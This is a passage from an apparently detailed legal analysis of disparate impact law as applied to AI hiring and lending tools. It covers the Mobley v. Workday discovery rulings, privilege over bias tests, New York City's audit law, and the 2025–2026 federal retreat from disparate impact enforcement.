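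Testers, who apply for jobs or homes they don't want, can supply comparison data. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court let a Black tester sue under the Fair Housing Act after a company falsely told her that it had no apartments available. The Seventh Circuit accepted testers under Title VII in *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), though the point is less settled elsewhere. Online testers usually have to create false profiles, which breaks most websites' terms of service. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. concluded that researchers would not commit a crime by breaking those terms to test hiring sites for discrimination.

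Unlike a firm that runs the matched-pair tests Borhani recommends, an outside tester sees only the employer's final response, which may reflect a recruiter's judgement as well as the model's score. Surveys, such as the one in *Huskey*, have the same weakness.

Mortgage applicants have the best public data. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, most lenders report the outcome of each application along with the applicant's race, sex and income, and the government publishes most of this data. It withholds credit scores, so a lender can argue that differences in creditworthiness explain a disparity in outcomes. Job applicants have no comparable national source.

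Consumer-reporting law might give plaintiffs some of the data they need. *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, alleges that a hiring-software company creates profiles and scores of applicants without adequate disclosure, Mills reports. If such a score is a consumer report, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an employer to give the applicant a copy before rejecting her because of it. She would then know that a model had scored her and what score it gave her, but she would still need other people's scores to prove a disparity.

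### The search for Workday's data

In *Mobley*, Laurel Beeler, a magistrate judge who assists Judge Lin, handled disputes over evidence. Mobley asked for the group membership of the people in the data that Workday had used to check its models for bias. Workday replied that "no such data exists", and Judge Beeler accepted that in her order of 19 May 2025. The reply is puzzling because testing for bias requires some indication of who belongs to which group, though a company could infer this from names or use invented CVs. Mobley had also asked for Workday's internal audits and for data on the applicants at several companies. Judge Beeler postponed ruling on both requests and asked for further written argument.

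The plaintiffs could also subpoena the employers, which means serving a legally binding demand for evidence on companies that are not parties to the case. Workday itself suggested this in its filings, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). The employers should have the scores if, as Mobley alleges, Workday's system passes its results to them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted this allegation when it certified the age collective. But the plaintiffs first had to find out which employers had used the AI features.

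On 29 July 2025, Judge Lin ordered Workday to list HiredScore's customers, according to Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025). The plaintiffs wanted people joining the age collective to pick out the employers they had applied to from a list of all Workday's customers. Workday objected that this would be unfair to its customers and could hurt it competitively. Judge Lin accepted that disclosing the general customer list could cause harm. HR Dive reports that in August she let Workday send an outside administrator a list of the employers that had enabled AI features, which the administrator would use to check each person's eligibility.

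The plaintiffs' lawyers received a customer list on 7 October 2025 but had sent no subpoenas by January 2026, when their request for class certification was nearly due. A week before the deadline, they asked for six more months. Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) that Workday's evidence strongly suggested the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel for the past seven months". They seemed to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months, and they never filed the argument that Judge Beeler had requested.

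Workday hadn't finished its own production either, so Judge Lin cancelled the deadline. But she asked the lawyers for a plan and raised the possibility of bringing in others to help. She was concerned about their resources as much as their diligence. The case could involve hundreds of millions of applicants, and a small legal team may be unable to use the discovery it wins.

The plaintiffs later subpoenaed employers, and by the end of May 2026 some had answered that the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday.

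### The order of 29 May 2026

The plaintiffs renewed their requests in April 2026, and Judge Beeler ruled on 29 May. She refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data, but she ordered it to produce reports about its own workforce.

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, and one question was whether it covered the bias tests. The Supreme Court held in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981) that the privilege does not protect the underlying facts. The plaintiffs argued that the test data, code and results were technical facts, even if a lawyer was in charge of the testing.

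*The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, explains why Judge Beeler disagreed. She relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth* (2004), in which a federal court in Georgia held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis are not privileged. A lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyse them can still be privileged, because they may reveal the lawyer's thinking.

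One of Workday's in-house lawyers stated in a declaration that the legal team chose the test data and that the tests were for legal advice. Workday had limited access to people who needed the tests for that purpose and had never submitted the results to a regulator. Judge Beeler found "more than mere direction by its attorneys" and held that the privilege covered the data, the code and the results.

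She also rejected the argument that Workday had waived the privilege. The plaintiffs pointed out that Workday had advertised its testing in a public "AI Fact Sheet" and shown 2023 test data for the Spotlight feature to an outside auditor. They also accused it of failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024. On the fact sheet, Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she said a company does not waive the privilege by mentioning outside court that its tests exist. Houston Harbaugh warns that Workday could lose the privilege if it cited favourable results in its defence.

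The request for customers' applicant data failed for a different reason. Under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party has to produce what is in its "possession, custody, or control", and Judge Beeler interpreted "control" as a legal right to obtain the data on demand. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) explains that Workday's standard contract makes each customer the owner of its content. According to Favro's *AI Governance*, the contract also requires Workday to keep the data confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and it allows a customer to ask a court to stop a disclosure. The plaintiffs argued that a court order would satisfy the exception for legally required disclosure, but Judge Beeler held that the exception gave Workday no right to the data on demand.

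This reasoning is a little circular, because the contract allowed Workday to comply with a court order and the plaintiffs were asking for one. Her test is the usual one in the Ninth Circuit, but courts in some other circuits ask whether a party has the practical ability to get the documents. A vendor that stores the data on its own systems could easily lose under that test.

The plaintiffs objected to Judge Beeler's decision, and on 15 June Judge Lin told Workday to address whether it had *possession* of the data, which Rule 34 lists separately from control. On 24 June she upheld the decision as "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard is deferential, so another district judge could reasonably decide the same questions differently.

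The plaintiffs won access to Workday's EEO-1 reports and its records for the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, the agency that oversees discrimination law for federal contractors. Workday screens its own applicants with the tools it sells, and Judge Beeler thought the documents relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. EEO-1 reports, which count employees by job category, race and sex, are of limited use. They don't include ages, and they leave out rejected applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from them. The contractor records may be more useful, since federal contractors have had to keep figures on applicants by race and sex.

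### What the plaintiffs ended up with

Accounts differ on whether Workday had to produce any of the data behind its tests. According to a published summary of an article by Silva Blanco, Medeiros and Ross (2026), in *Behind the Privilege Shield*, Workday had to produce the historical data it used in its bias audits. Neither Maatman and colleagues nor Houston Harbaugh mentions such an order, and both describe the test data themselves as privileged. Their accounts are more likely to be right because they describe the ruling in detail and quote from it.

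According to the Workday filing that Bot Mutiny summarises, the plaintiffs had some data by November 2026 but no ages. This gap is serious for the age collective but unsurprising. Employers seldom ask for a date of birth, because a rejected applicant could use the question as evidence of age discrimination.

An analyst could estimate applicants' ages from graduation years, or by matching names to public records such as voter rolls. But the plaintiffs may have made matching impossible by admitting, in their subpoenas to employers, that they did not need names. Because of that admission, Judge Beeler treated their request to Workday for applicants' names as moot. Leaving out names protects applicants' privacy and makes a subpoena harder to resist, but it also prevents an expert from using surnames to estimate race where applicants did not report it.

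Subpoenaing employers one at a time is slow, and an employer can object that a subpoena is too burdensome, but the plaintiffs may not need records from every employer. Suppose a tool passes 30% of younger applicants and 27% of older ones, and each employer has 250 applicants in each group. One employer's records would show a gap of only 0.7 standard deviations, but the combined records of forty would show a gap of 4.7. If the plaintiffs chose the forty at random, they could also answer any complaint that they had picked the worst cases.

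### Whether bias tests should be privileged

The best argument for Judge Beeler's ruling is that companies will test more if the results can't be used against them. A vendor that finds a disparity can tell its lawyers and fix the model without creating evidence for a lawsuit. Lenders fear that their search records would help plaintiffs, which suggests that companies do consider this risk in practice.

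The Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar argument in *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990). Rosalie Tung had complained of discrimination after the university denied her tenure, and the university wanted to withhold her colleagues' confidential reviews, arguing that disclosure would make reviewers less candid. The Court ordered disclosure partly because such files may contain the only evidence of discrimination. But the university was asking for a new privilege, whereas Workday relied on a long-established one.

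The ruling's drawback is that it can keep plaintiffs from seeing the most informative tests anyone has run. Judge Beeler thought the bias tests had probative value, though she said they were not the best evidence of disparate impact. A vendor can now reassure customers that it tests for bias while refusing to show rejected applicants the results.

The ruling is more convincing about the choice of data than about the results. If a lawyer picks six kinds of job to test, the list may reveal which ones worried her, but a finding that one group passed at 0.7 times another's rate reveals much less about her thinking. A judge could order a company to disclose only the results, although they would be hard to interpret without knowing which applicants they covered.

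The testing may also not have been done mainly for legal reasons. When a communication serves more than one purpose, the Ninth Circuit asks which was primary, and a company that sells hiring software has obvious commercial reasons to check it for bias. Workday's fact sheet suggests that the testing also helped to sell the product. Judge Beeler accepted the company's declaration, but another judge might not accept a weaker one.

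Other courts have refused to protect AI-related material when lawyers played little part in making it. Favro contrasts *Mobley* with *United States v. Heppner* (2026), in which a criminal defendant had generated 31 documents with the chatbot Claude. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a party claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs, but the court found it was a business document. Neither case involved a bias test, so neither directly conflicts with Judge Beeler's ruling. *United States v. Richey* (2011) may be more useful to plaintiffs, because the Ninth Circuit held that the privilege does not cover material prepared for submission to the tax authorities. By the same reasoning, a company that tests its model because a regulator requires a report would probably have to disclose that test.

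A defendant may also decide to rely on its own tests. In an age discrimination case, an employer that wants credit for assessing a tool's effect on older workers will have to show the court the results. If defendants had a duty to search for alternatives, as Black and colleagues propose, more of them would need to use their tests as evidence.

Even a broad privilege would matter less if plaintiffs could test the tools themselves on raw applicant data, which is not privileged under *Suboh*. In *Mobley*, Workday's customers, the employers, own that data. Judge Beeler's two refusals are each defensible, but together they leave the plaintiffs dependent on employers that have no reason to help.

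### Records that employers must keep

Plaintiffs can get data through a subpoena only if the employer or lender still has it. Federal regulations generally require private employers to keep applications and other hiring records for one year, and lenders to keep credit applications for 25 months. California requires employers to keep hiring records longer. Once someone files a discrimination charge against an employer, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends.

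These rules work poorly in a suit against a vendor. The age-discrimination collective in *Mobley* reaches back to September 2020, but the plaintiffs had sent no subpoenas by mid-January 2026. By then, an employer not accused of discrimination could lawfully have deleted its older records.

The rules also don't make clear how much of an AI system they cover. A score the employer keeps is a hiring record, and CDF Labor Law advises employers to save application data as well as the application forms. But the federal rules don't mention model versions. If a vendor overwrites the version that produced the scores, an expert may be able to measure the disparity but not rerun the applications through it to find the cause.

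Missing data can help a plaintiff. Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep information on the impact of their selection procedures by race, sex and ethnic group. If an employer has not done so, and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the relevant labour market, federal agencies may infer that the procedure had an adverse impact. Courts do not have to draw this inference, and it does not extend to age claims, which the Guidelines do not cover.

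Courts can also penalise the loss of evidence. In *Byrnie v. Town of Cromwell* (2001), the Second Circuit held that an employer's failure to keep hiring records required by a federal regulation could support an inference against the employer. But since 2015, a federal court can presume that lost electronic data were unfavourable only if the party that lost them intended to deprive the other side of them. A company that deletes scores on a fixed schedule, with no lawsuit in prospect, would rarely have that intent.

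### New York City's public audits

New York City requires some employers to publish the figures a plaintiff needs. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool in advance. For each sex, each racial group and each combination of the two, the summary has to give the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rate, and the ratio of that rate to the highest group's rate. Anyone can run a significance test on those numbers, and the employer can't claim privilege over them because it has published them.

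The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool. The audits do not have to cover age or disability, so they help little with two of the claims in *Mobley*. An auditor may also pool data from several employers, which can hide a disparity at one of them. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers initially decide whether their own tools do.

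In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection that called its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". Mills reports that the main problems were misrouted complaints and superficial reviews of the bias audits that employers had posted. The department had found one violation among 32 companies. The comptroller's staff re-examined the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

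Enforcement that relies on complaints was always likely to miss most violations, because an applicant who never received a notice has no reason to suspect that a tool screened her. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. The department can impose a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for a year could therefore owe several hundred thousand dollars, so many firms would find it cheaper to publish an audit if they expected the city to check.

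### The evidence for each part of a claim

The table lists the evidence that would prove each part of a claim against an AI screening system, who usually has it, and how a plaintiff can try to get it.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would prove it | Who holds it | How to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law covers the defendant | Contracts, product settings, records of how often recruiters overrode the tool | Vendor and employer | Marketing material before the suit, then discovery and subpoenas |
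| A specific practice caused the disparity | Dates when each feature was on, applicants' scores, what recruiters did next | Employer; the vendor knows which customers enabled a feature | Rejection times for the complaint, then a customer list and subpoenas |
| The groups had different outcomes | Selection rates among real applicants | Employer or lender; often nobody has ages | Local Law 144 summaries, mortgage data, subpoenas, estimates of race or age |
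| The practice lacks a justification (the defendant must prove that it has one) | Validation studies, job analyses, performance records | Vendor and employer | The defendant must disclose the evidence it relies on; discovery for the rest |
| A less discriminatory alternative exists | Rejected versions of the model, training data, development tests | Vendor, or a lender that builds its own models | Discovery with limits on who may see trade secrets; privilege may block tests that lawyers curated |
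| Each member belongs in a group lawsuit | A record that the tool scored, ranked or screened that person | Employer, often on the vendor's servers | The administrator's list of employers, then each employer's logs |

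## The constitutional challenge and the federal withdrawal from enforcement

The Constitution's equal protection guarantee forbids American governments to treat people differently because of race without an exceptionally strong reason. Critics of disparate impact argue that the doctrine gets around this rule. They say a firm that could lose a lawsuit over a racial gap has a motive to change its decisions until the gap closes, and if it does so because of race, Congress has pushed it to act in a way that the Constitution forbids Congress to act itself. The guarantee does not bind private employers, so the critics' complaint is about the statute and the agencies that enforce it.

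The pressure exists, but a firm can respond without preferring anyone by race. It can prove that the practice is job related, drop it, or relax it for everyone. *Griggs* also helped white workers without diplomas, and about two-thirds of white men in North Carolina had none. A model's user has similar options. In the earlier bell-curve example, a cut-off at group A's average passed 50% of A and 31% of B. Lowering it by one standard deviation would pass about 84% of A and 69% of B. This would raise the ratio of B's pass rate to A's from 0.62 to 0.82, and everyone in A who passed before would still pass. Much of the dispute is about whether the law may push an employer towards such a change *because* of its racial effect.

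### Ricci v. DeStefano

In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave 118 firefighters exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%) and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates (20%). Under the city's rules, only the highest scorers could be promoted, and all of them were white except two Hispanic candidates for captain. City officials feared a disparate impact suit, so they discarded the results and promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued for disparate treatment.

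The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4 in 2009. It held that the city had discarded the results because of race, which Title VII forbids unless the employer has "a strong basis in evidence" for believing that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The pass rates were far below the four-fifths threshold, but the Court said that this prima facie case was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative, and it had no such evidence.

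The majority decided the case on the statute and left the constitutional question open. Justice Scalia, in a concurrence that no other Justice joined, predicted that "the war between disparate impact and equal protection" would come sooner or later. In his view, the doctrine puts "a racial thumb on the scales" because employers have to examine the racial results of their policies and act on them. He thought the doctrine might be defensible as an evidentiary tool to "smoke out" hidden intentional discrimination, but he doubted that the existing provisions fit that description, since an employer cannot escape liability by showing good faith.

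### What Students for Fair Admissions and Callais added

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Court struck down admissions systems that considered each applicant's race. Disparate impact law does not require anything like that, so the decision did not address it directly. But the Court accepted very few reasons for using race, one of which was remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute. A statistical gap in a model's output would not normally count as such an instance.

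*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is a more direct threat, because it concerned another statute that Congress aimed at results. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act forbids voting practices that result in unequal opportunity for minority voters. After a court found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated section 2, the state drew a second majority-Black district, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination. The Supreme Court ruled for the challengers, six to three, and read section 2 to impose liability only where the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". A plaintiff who offers an alternative map must also show that the map would achieve all of the state's legitimate aims "just as well".

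The Court could do the same to Title VII, but the two statutes differ. Removing an unjustified hiring test does not sort people by race, as drawing a majority-Black district does. Congress also wrote a justification defence and burdens of proof into Title VII in 1991, so a court has less room to create its own limits. However, an unsigned opinion of 2 June 2026 in *Allen v. Milligan* referred to the tension between claims of this kind and a colour-blind Constitution. A supportive commentary, Reason's *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), suggests that this brief opinion may become more significant than *Callais* because it extends the reasoning beyond voting law.

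### Whether choosing a fairer model is disparate treatment

The constitutional argument matters for AI even if the courts never strike anything down, because it affects how a firm may fix a disparity. Suppose the groups in the employer's case are racial. The first model advanced 300 people from group A and 100 from group B, and the alternative advanced 280 and 120 with almost the same accuracy. The employer picks the alternative because its gap is smaller. Twenty people from A lose a place, and one of them sues for disparate treatment.

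Her best argument is that the employer looked at race before it chose. Under the 1991 Act, a plaintiff wins by showing that race was "a motivating factor" for an employment practice, even if other factors also motivated it. The Act also forbids employers to "otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, which might cover changing models after the test has been scored. If she belongs to the majority, she faces no extra burden under the Supreme Court's decision in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). The Office of Legal Counsel takes the broad position that race-neutral actions intended to alter racial balance are intentional discrimination against members of the group "who are balanced down".

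The employer can reply that it treated her as it treated everyone else. The alternative has one cut-off and no field for race, so her score would have been the same if she had belonged to group B. The majority in *Ricci* said that Title VII lets an employer consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give people of every race a fair opportunity. In *Inclusive Communities*, the Court said that "mere awareness of race" did not doom a housing authority's efforts. Kim argued in a 2022 article on race-aware algorithms that many ways of reducing bias do not discriminate against white people and so need no special justification. The first model was one of many that were about equally accurate, and the twenty people had no right to have the employer use it.

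The closest precedent is probably *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). The county was under a consent decree with the Justice Department over its police hiring. It gave about 25,000 candidates a 25-part entrance exam. After examining the results, its advisers counted only nine parts, a combination that was valid enough and disadvantaged Black candidates less. Candidates who said they lost places because of this choice sued. The Second Circuit rejected their claim because the county had scored everyone in the same way, and wanting to reduce the harm to Black candidates was not the same as wanting to harm others. Choosing among trained models by accuracy and disparity is very similar. But the decision came before *Ricci*, and a judge persuaded by *Callais* might not follow it.

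The risk also depends on how race enters the process. From least to most risky, an employer could:

1. **Improve what the model predicts**, for example by replacing biased supervisors' ratings with error counts. This has a good business reason whatever its effect on the gap.
2. **Train several models without race and compare their gaps.** Race affects the choice of model but none of the scoring rules.
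3. **Penalise the gap during training**, using applicants' race, and then remove race before the model scores anyone. The penalty can teach the model to reward a trait that has nothing to do with the work, such as a postcode, merely because it is common in group B.
4. **Use race when scoring applicants**, as an input or through separate cut-offs. This is explicit disparate treatment.

Most of the uncertainty concerns penalised training. An applicant's own race does not affect her score, but applicants' race has influenced the model's weights. If the model rewards irrelevant proxies for race, a court could see it as a disguised racial preference. An employer could reduce the risk by checking that every input still helps to predict performance.

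The employer's legal risk also depends on when it changes models. An employer that scores 1,500 applicants, sees the gap and rescores them all with another model has acted much as New Haven did, and would need a strong basis in evidence. It might have one if an expert has already shown that the alternative is equally good. An employer that compares models before accepting applications is much safer. Retraining between rounds of hiring is an intermediate case, in which *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) helps the employer. Buffalo had replaced an old promotion list with one from a new exam, and the Second Circuit treated this as a general overhaul, unlike New Haven's rejection of particular results.

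Under current precedent, an employer that chooses a race-blind model before using it should win a legal challenge to that choice. But the outcome is not certain, which helps explain why some lenders keep race data from their modellers.

### The Office of Legal Counsel opinion

In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions were constitutional as the EEOC applied them. The office answered on 9 June that they were not, but it did not call the statute itself void. It made three corrections to reach a narrower reading, under which the provisions cover only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

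The correction to business necessity would change the most. An employer would have to show only that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. The Office of Legal Counsel lists aptitude tests and high school graduation requirements among the practices that are presumptively job related. The Supreme Court struck down both kinds of requirement in *Griggs*. The employer in the running example could probably defend its model without any validation study. So could a firm that ranked CVs with a general-purpose language model, because the contents of a CV are plausibly related to work. A plaintiff would have to find a nearly irrational model, such as one that scored applicants on corrupted data.

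The Office's position is hard to reconcile with the 1991 Act. Even *Wards Cove*, which Congress rejected as too lenient, required a practice to serve the employer's goals in a significant way, and "convenient" is a lower standard. A presumption in the employer's favour also seems inconsistent with the requirement that the employer "demonstrate" job-relatedness. The Office relies on *Inclusive Communities*, but that case interpreted the Fair Housing Act, which contains no such words.

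The Office of Legal Counsel would require a plaintiff to show that the practice itself caused the disparity, not external factors or the employer's other practices. She would have to allege facts supporting this in her complaint, before she can demand any data. Mobley's hundred rejections, some in the middle of the night, might not have been enough to meet this requirement. A vendor could also argue that unequal schooling or credit histories caused the disparity and that its model merely recorded them, an argument with which Duke Power would have won its case.

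The Office answers that *Griggs* involved a serious risk of intentional discrimination. The facts give this some support, since Duke Power had segregated its jobs and introduced its tests on the day Title VII took effect. But the Supreme Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory purpose and still held it liable. That ruling is difficult to explain if the doctrine exists only to detect hidden intent.

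Under the last correction, the plaintiff would have to prove that her alternative is equally effective, counting its cost and other burdens, and the employer would win if this was reasonably debatable. The model that found 278 good employees instead of 280 would therefore probably fail as an alternative, and Upstart would win its disagreement with its monitor. When the Office of Legal Counsel quotes Title VII on this step, it inserts "an equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice". Those words are not in the statute and reflect *Wards Cove*, not the earlier law that Congress told courts to follow.

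The correction also conflicts with the Office's own view of race-conscious decisions. Suppose a plaintiff's expert finds an equally good model with a smaller racial gap. According to the Office, an employer's refusal to adopt it would suggest a discriminatory motive. But adopting it to narrow the gap looks like the race-neutral "balancing" that the Office calls intentional discrimination. The employer could try to show that it switched for another reason, but a doctrine that leaves employers relying on that defense is at least as awkward as the one the Office wants to replace.

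A footnote in the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion excludes the age discrimination statute, because age classifications are not constitutionally suspect as racial ones are. The opinion's reasoning therefore threatens the race claims in *Mobley* but not the age collective of more than 15,000 people. The Office also insists that disparate impact protects majority groups equally. If an employer screens CVs with a language model that favours women, as several models did in experiments, rejected men could bring a disparate-impact claim.

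### The replies and the opinion's legal force

On 1 July 2026 a group of former federal equal-employment officials, including the former EEOC chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a detailed reply, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises. The former officials argue that Title VII has never been limited to motive, because its 1964 text already prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They also object that the Justice Department relied on Scalia's solo concurrence and ignored how the *Ricci* majority had reconciled the two theories of discrimination. They add that *Callais* arose from deliberate race-based redistricting and has no bearing on employment tests.

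The argument from the text is the strongest of these, and the 1991 Act makes it stronger. In that Act, Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII with its own burdens of proof, so the Office of Legal Counsel understates what Congress did when it says Congress "acquiesced" in the doctrine.

The former officials are less convincing when they say the Justice Department identified no evidence of pressure on employers to make race-based decisions. *Ricci* is an example of such pressure, and lenders told interviewers that they looked for fairer models mainly because government examiners expected it. Still, those lenders were looking for a single model to apply to everyone, which is very different from a quota.

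In their reply, the former officials also call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions, and say the opinion seems designed to let employers use screening tools they have not properly validated. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, adds that these tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. An employer that cannot explain the rejections would lose under a strict reading of business necessity, but under the Justice Department's reading it might need to show only a plausible link between the tool and the job.

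Federal agencies normally follow the Office's opinions, but courts do not have to. Husch Blackwell, a law firm that advises employers, warns that the opinion "is not law" and that an employer who abandons validated hiring criteria because of it takes a legal risk. The Justice Department, by contrast, told businesses in a press release that they could use aptitude tests and criminal background checks without fear of violating Title VII merely because groups got different results. That statement fairly predicts what the government will do, but it does not protect businesses from private suits. Lower courts must follow *Griggs* and the 1991 Act until Congress or the Supreme Court changes the law.

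The constitutionality of disparate impact liability could reach the Supreme Court in more than one way. A writer at Reason suspects that the EEOC will sue firms that made race-conscious decisions to avoid disparate impact claims, which would put that question directly before the courts. A vendor or employer that loses a disparate impact case could also raise the constitutional argument.

### What the agencies have changed

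The withdrawal began with Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability and to review their regulations. The order claims that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ (quoted in HUD, 2026). This misdescribes Title VII, under which a difference in outcomes alone does not establish a prima facie case.

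**Employment.** In September 2025 the EEOC told its offices to close pending charges based on disparate impact and to notify the workers of their right to sue. These workers have already met Title VII's requirement to file a charge before going to court, so they keep their claims, but they lose an investigator who could demand an employer's records. They also lose the possibility of the EEOC suing on their behalf. The Supreme Court held in *General Telephone Co. v. EEOC* (1980) that the agency can sue for many workers without certifying a class, an issue that has taken up much of the litigation in *Mobley*.

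The EEOC rescinded its guidance on voluntary affirmative action on 30 June 2026. In late October it revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records, as Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported. The Uniform Guidelines are still in force, although the Office of Legal Counsel called their validation rules unlawful, counting 34 "essential" documentation requirements for criterion studies alone. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the agency has sent a proposal to rescind the Guidelines to the White House for review. If they are rescinded, judges could still use the four-fifths rule and the validation standards, but only as far as they find them persuasive.

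The EEOC is also trying to end the annual EEO-1 workforce reports that large employers file, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026). The court ordered Workday to produce these reports, but losing them would do little harm to most claims against screening tools, because the reports leave out rejected applicants.

**Programmes that receive federal money.** The Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations by final rule in December 2025. The Transportation Department announced in June 2026 that it was rescinding its own provisions (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed on 23 July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026). These changes may have more effect than any of the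 others because, since *Sandoval*, only agencies could enforce the disparate impact regulations under Title VI. When an agency repeals its own, nobody can enforce them. A school district that used a model to select pupils for discipline would now face a Title VI claim only if someone could prove intentional discrimination.

**Housing.** In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the issue to the courts. It reasoned that after *Loper Bright* judges no longer defer to its reading of the Fair Housing Act, and said the change would not affect anyone's rights. Comments closed on 13 February, but HUD does not appear to have issued a final rule. Tenants could still bring disparate impact claims without the regulation, because the Supreme Court recognized those claims in *Inclusive Communities*. But they would lose a uniform national test, and their claims would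 depend more on how strictly their own appeals court reads "robust causality".

The CFPB issued its final rule on credit discrimination on 22 April 2026. Bradley Arant Boult Cummings' *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) explains that the rule rejects disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and changes the rules for special credit programmes. PRIA (2026), a service that tracks federal rules, gives 21 July as the rule's effective date. The National Fair Housing Alliance, the California non-profit Rise Economy and other groups sued in Washington, D.C. on 27 May. Casey (2026), in *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*, reports that the groups want the court to vacate the rule as arbitrary, beyond the agency's authority and issued without the procedures Congress requires. If they win,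 the old regulation would return, but a court would still have to decide whether the Act itself supports that regulation.

**Consumer protection.** On 7 August 2026 the FTC declared that its past disparate impact claims had exceeded its powers under both the credit statute and its authority over unfair business practices. It will continue to bring disparate treatment claims against lenders. According to Cooley's *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*, the agency also loosened the obligations in three Biden-era settlements. It could perhaps still sue a company such as Rite Aid for careless use of facial recognition, but by its own account it could no longer object that the errors fell mostly on people of some races.

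### The school admissions case before the Supreme Court

On 19 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Association for Education Fairness v. Montgomery County Board of Education*, a case about admissions to four selective public middle schools in Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that the share of Asian American students fell after the district began considering poverty at applicants' previous schools. At one school the share fell from 45.6% to 31.5%, according to the parents' complaint. The district now uses a lottery, and pupils from affluent schools need higher test scores to enter it. The parents say the district designed these neutral rules to reduce Asian American admissions. The school board's *Brief in Opposition* (2026) describes the current policy as a response to the pandemic.

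The lower courts dismissed the case because Asian Americans still made up at least as large a share of admitted students as of applicants. The Supreme Court will decide whether plaintiffs who challenge a neutral admissions policy as racially discriminatory must show that their group did worse than its share of the applicants. Somin (2026) argues in *Supreme Court Will Hear Case on "Facially Neutral" Discrimination Against Asian Students* that they should not have to, because evidence of an unconstitutional motive already obliges the government to defend its policy. Choosing what to compare the new policy with is difficult, because if any fall from the previous year's figures counts as harm, the old policy becomes the standard even if nobody had a good reason for it. The Court usually decides a case accepted in October by early the following July.

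The case is about intentional discrimination by a public body, so neither answer would decide whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are valid. But the lower courts' test could also be applied to a choice between models. In the running example, group A made up 67% of applicants, 75% of those the first model advanced and 70% of those the alternative advanced. Under that test, switching to the alternative has no disparate impact on group A, because its share of those advanced still exceeds its share of applicants. If the Court instead compares the new result with the old one, the fall from 75% to 70% could be enough to show disparate impact.

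A ruling for the school board would therefore make it safer for public employers to choose fairer models, and private employers could cite it by analogy. A narrow ruling for the parents would let more claims like theirs proceed without changing what counts as a discriminatory purpose. A broad ruling that any neutral policy chosen for its racial effect is presumptively unconstitutional would affect statutory claims the most. Morenoff, Shapiro and Burrus (2026), in *Amicus Brief*, object that the district crafted its rules "with an eye toward racial outcomes", a phrase that also describes a search for a less discriminatory model. If the Court adopted their view, defendants would argue that Title VII cannot penalise them for refusing to search for one. Age and disability claims would be largely unaffected.

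### What private plaintiffs keep

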